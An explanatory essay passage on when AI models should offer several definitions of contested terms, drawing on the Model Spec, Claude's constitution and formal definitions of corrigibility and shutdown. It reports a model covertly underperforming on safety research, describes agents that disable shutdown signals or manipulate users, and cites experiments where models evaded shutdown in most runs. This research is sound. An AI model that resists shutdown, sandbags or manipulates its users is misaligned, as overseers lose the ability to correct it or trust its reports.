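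Returning several definitions also makes readers compare them. If 1,000 people each spend five extra minutes on alternatives, and 50 of them choose differently as a result, each changed choice takes 100 minutes of reading. That is easily worthwhile for a definition in a clinical guideline, but not for one in a pub quiz. A model can reduce the reading time by describing each alternative in one line and expanding on it when someone asks. Some students who used Ye and colleagues' system found the amount of material a burden, so the length of the list matters even when its contents are good.

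Researchers and developers often need a working definition. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* accepts that combining people's judgments into one preferred response can be useful when a system must choose an action. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a test that inserts requests to shut down into recordings of AI agents at work, and scoring the test requires deciding what counts as a suitable response. A team therefore has good reason to adopt one definition for one task, but this doesn't require the model to hide other definitions.

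The most serious objection to offering several definitions is that a model can steer the choice by putting one first, wording its rivals badly or leaving a good rival out. A single definition steers people at least as much, but a list can look impartial when it isn't. Silent omissions are a concern because *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, reported that the company's GPT-6 Astra model had underperformed on some safety research without saying so. As with Ye and colleagues' completeness check, a model is a poor judge of whether its own list is complete.

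As a compromise, the model could recommend one definition for a stated purpose and briefly describe the others. It would also give a case in which each alternative leads to a different result, and explain what would change its recommendation. This answers the complaint about commitment and most of the complaint about effort, and it gives a research team a definition to use. The model could still steer people, since many readers will take the recommendation and ignore the rest, but an open recommendation is easier to challenge than a slanted list.

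Returning more than one definition seems the best default for a contested term when the choice between them has consequences. One definition is enough for a term like "prime number", or when the purpose is already clear from the conversation.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from 29 October 2026, announced a version of the document that describes how OpenAI's models should behave. This version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and honesty includes being truthful about uncertainty. Both values are reasons to tell people when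 their choice of definition matters. The update also explains how a model should use conversations and memories to work out what someone intends, which will often be a reason to give only the definition that suits them.

Earlier versions of the Model Spec had more specific rules. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version told models to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum and, in a separate guideline, to state their assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. The rule about perspectives concerns opinions, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. The guideline about assumptions fits definitions better, because how many people are rich depends on what "rich" means. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) applied a similar idea to actions. An assistant asked to "clean up my desktop" might delete all the files, so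 it should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice, so the earlier rules are probably still a fair guide. Mowshowitz also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Choosing among several respectable definitions is usually a hard case.

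In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on genuinely contested questions. This again mainly concerns opinions. The constitution doesn't define words such as "good" and "ethical" exactly and relies on their ordinary meaning. Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to write training data, so a misreading of one of these words could spread to many examples.

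Under a rule in Claude's constitution, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. A model would break this rule if it knowingly left a good definition out of a list it presented as complete, but not if it gave one definition and mentioned that others exist.

None of these rules covers when a model should give several definitions of a technical term. A developer could add such a rule fairly easily, for instance by asking models to mention a rival definition whenever it would change the answer.

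### Corrigibility

Corrigibility is, roughly, an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term in 2015. They informally described a corrigible agent as one that tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or report them, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes.

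The original paper's formal requirements differ from its informal ones. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, paraphrases the formal requirements as five demands. The agent must shut down when asked, must not prevent people from asking, must not bring about its own shutdown, must build only agents that also respect shutdown commands, and must otherwise pursue its goal. This list omits honesty and repair, which are on the informal list, and adds pursuing the goal. A model could therefore take its definition from one of the paper's lists and leave out some of the requirements in the other.

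Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, proposed a variant called shutdown instructability. In their model, an agent acts, a person either requests shutdown (H = 0) or doesn't, and the agent then shuts down (S = 0) or continues. U is the value of the outcome to the person, with 0 as a neutral level. The definition has three conditions:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The agent would certainly shut down if someone made the request, even in a situation where the person would not in fact make it.
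- Vigilance: the person requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect continuing to be worse than shutting down.
- Caution: the expected value of U if the agent shuts down is at least 0. This stops an agent from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable.

Together, the conditions guarantee that the expected value of U is at least 0. If continuing looks worse than shutdown, the person asks the agent to shut down and it obeys. Otherwise, continuing is expected to be at least as good as shutdown, and the caution condition ensures that shutdown is no worse than neutral on average.

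Nayebi proved that the requirements Soares and colleagues set do not guarantee that an agent benefits the people who supervise it. For example, an agent may obey every command and never touch its off switch while an inattentive supervisor lets it do harm. So the claim that corrigible agents benefit their supervisors is a theorem under Carey and Everitt's definition but false under Nayebi's. Someone who had seen only one of these definitions would not know that the claim depends on which one is used.

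Some surprising systems count as shutdown instructable too. A chatbot that switches itself off at the start of every conversation meets all three conditions if switching off does no harm, although nobody would want it. Carey and Everitt also acknowledge that an agent could meet them while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power, if it did enough good, such as curing cancer.

Shutdown alignment requires an agent to shut down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. Suppose half of a chatbot's users value a conversation at 1 and half at −1, and shutdown is worth 0. A chatbot that leaves users alone and obeys them produces an average value of 1/2. A chatbot that manipulates users into requesting the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they request, also produces 1/2. The manipulative chatbot is shutdown aligned because it always stops when it should.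 But if users came to care only about being obeyed, its value would fall to −1, worse than shutting down. A set of definitions should include shutdown alignment as a contrast to corrigibility, since people who want an agent that does the right thing without supervision may ask for a corrigible one by mistake.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, defines corrigibility as a property of goals instead of behaviour. A goal is corrigible if the best actions would always be the same even if people's attempts to update the goal were guaranteed to fail. The goal of an agent that takes a detour to disable a shutdown signal usually fails this test, because with the guarantee the agent would have no reason to take the detour. Taken literally, though, the definition also covers a goal that directly rewards the agent for disabling the signal, since the guarantee would not change that agent's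 best actions. Hudson's method for building corrigible goals avoids this. It lets the agent refuse updates without penalty, rewards each action as if the agent had refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting.

Hudson reports that this works for nearly any goal without loss of performance, while Nayebi proved that no single reward function can meet all five of the 2015 requirements across a broad class of environments. The definitions explain only part of this apparent conflict. Nayebi's theorem covers agents that add up rewards over many steps, but Hudson's agents consider only the reward for their next action. A useful set of definitions would therefore describe the kind of agent each one assumes.

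Another disagreement is whether an agent may ask for its own shutdown. The 2015 requirements prohibit an agent from causing a shutdown request, for good reason. In Hudson's example, an agent rewarded for accepting shutdown goes out of its way to trigger more requests. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) drops the prohibition because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage shutdown. If an agent finds a fatal error in its own plan and urges its operators to turn it off, it violates the 2015 requirements but not Thorstad's requirements.

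Thorstad also defines a narrower problem, limited to situations where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. The choice of definition affects how experiments are interpreted. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three models that are now outdated (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. This is a clear failure under a definition that requires obedience everywhere, but Thorstad points out that it is weak evidence about catastrophes, because nothing harmful was at stake. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

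A useful answer to "What is corrigibility?" would first separate accepting corrections of any kind, which Hudson's definition covers, from accepting shutdown, which is Thorstad's and Carey and Everitt's subject. It could then offer something like this:

| Definition | Purpose it suits | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| The five requirements in Nayebi | Designing an agent that accepts shutdown and still does its job | Harm that an inattentive supervisor fails to stop |
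| Shutdown instructability (Carey and Everitt) | Showing that an agent and its supervisor are safe together | An agent that always shuts down |
| Corrigible goals (Hudson) | Choosing what to reward in training | A goal that rewards blocking updates for its own sake |
| Shutdown before a catastrophe (Thorstad) | Assessing arguments about existential risk | Resisting shutdown when little is at stake |

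The four definitions classify some agents the same way. For example, an agent fails all four if it makes an effort to block a shutdown request only so that it can continue towards its goal and cause a catastrophe.

A model could recommend Carey and Everitt's obedience condition alone to someone who wants to test a deployed assistant. Testers can check obedience from the assistant's behaviour, whereas vigilance and caution both depend on what is truly good for the user. The model should add that the condition covers all situations but testers can try only some, and that an assistant could pass while keeping its supervisor badly informed. The testers should then report their result as obedience to shutdown requests, not as corrigibility.
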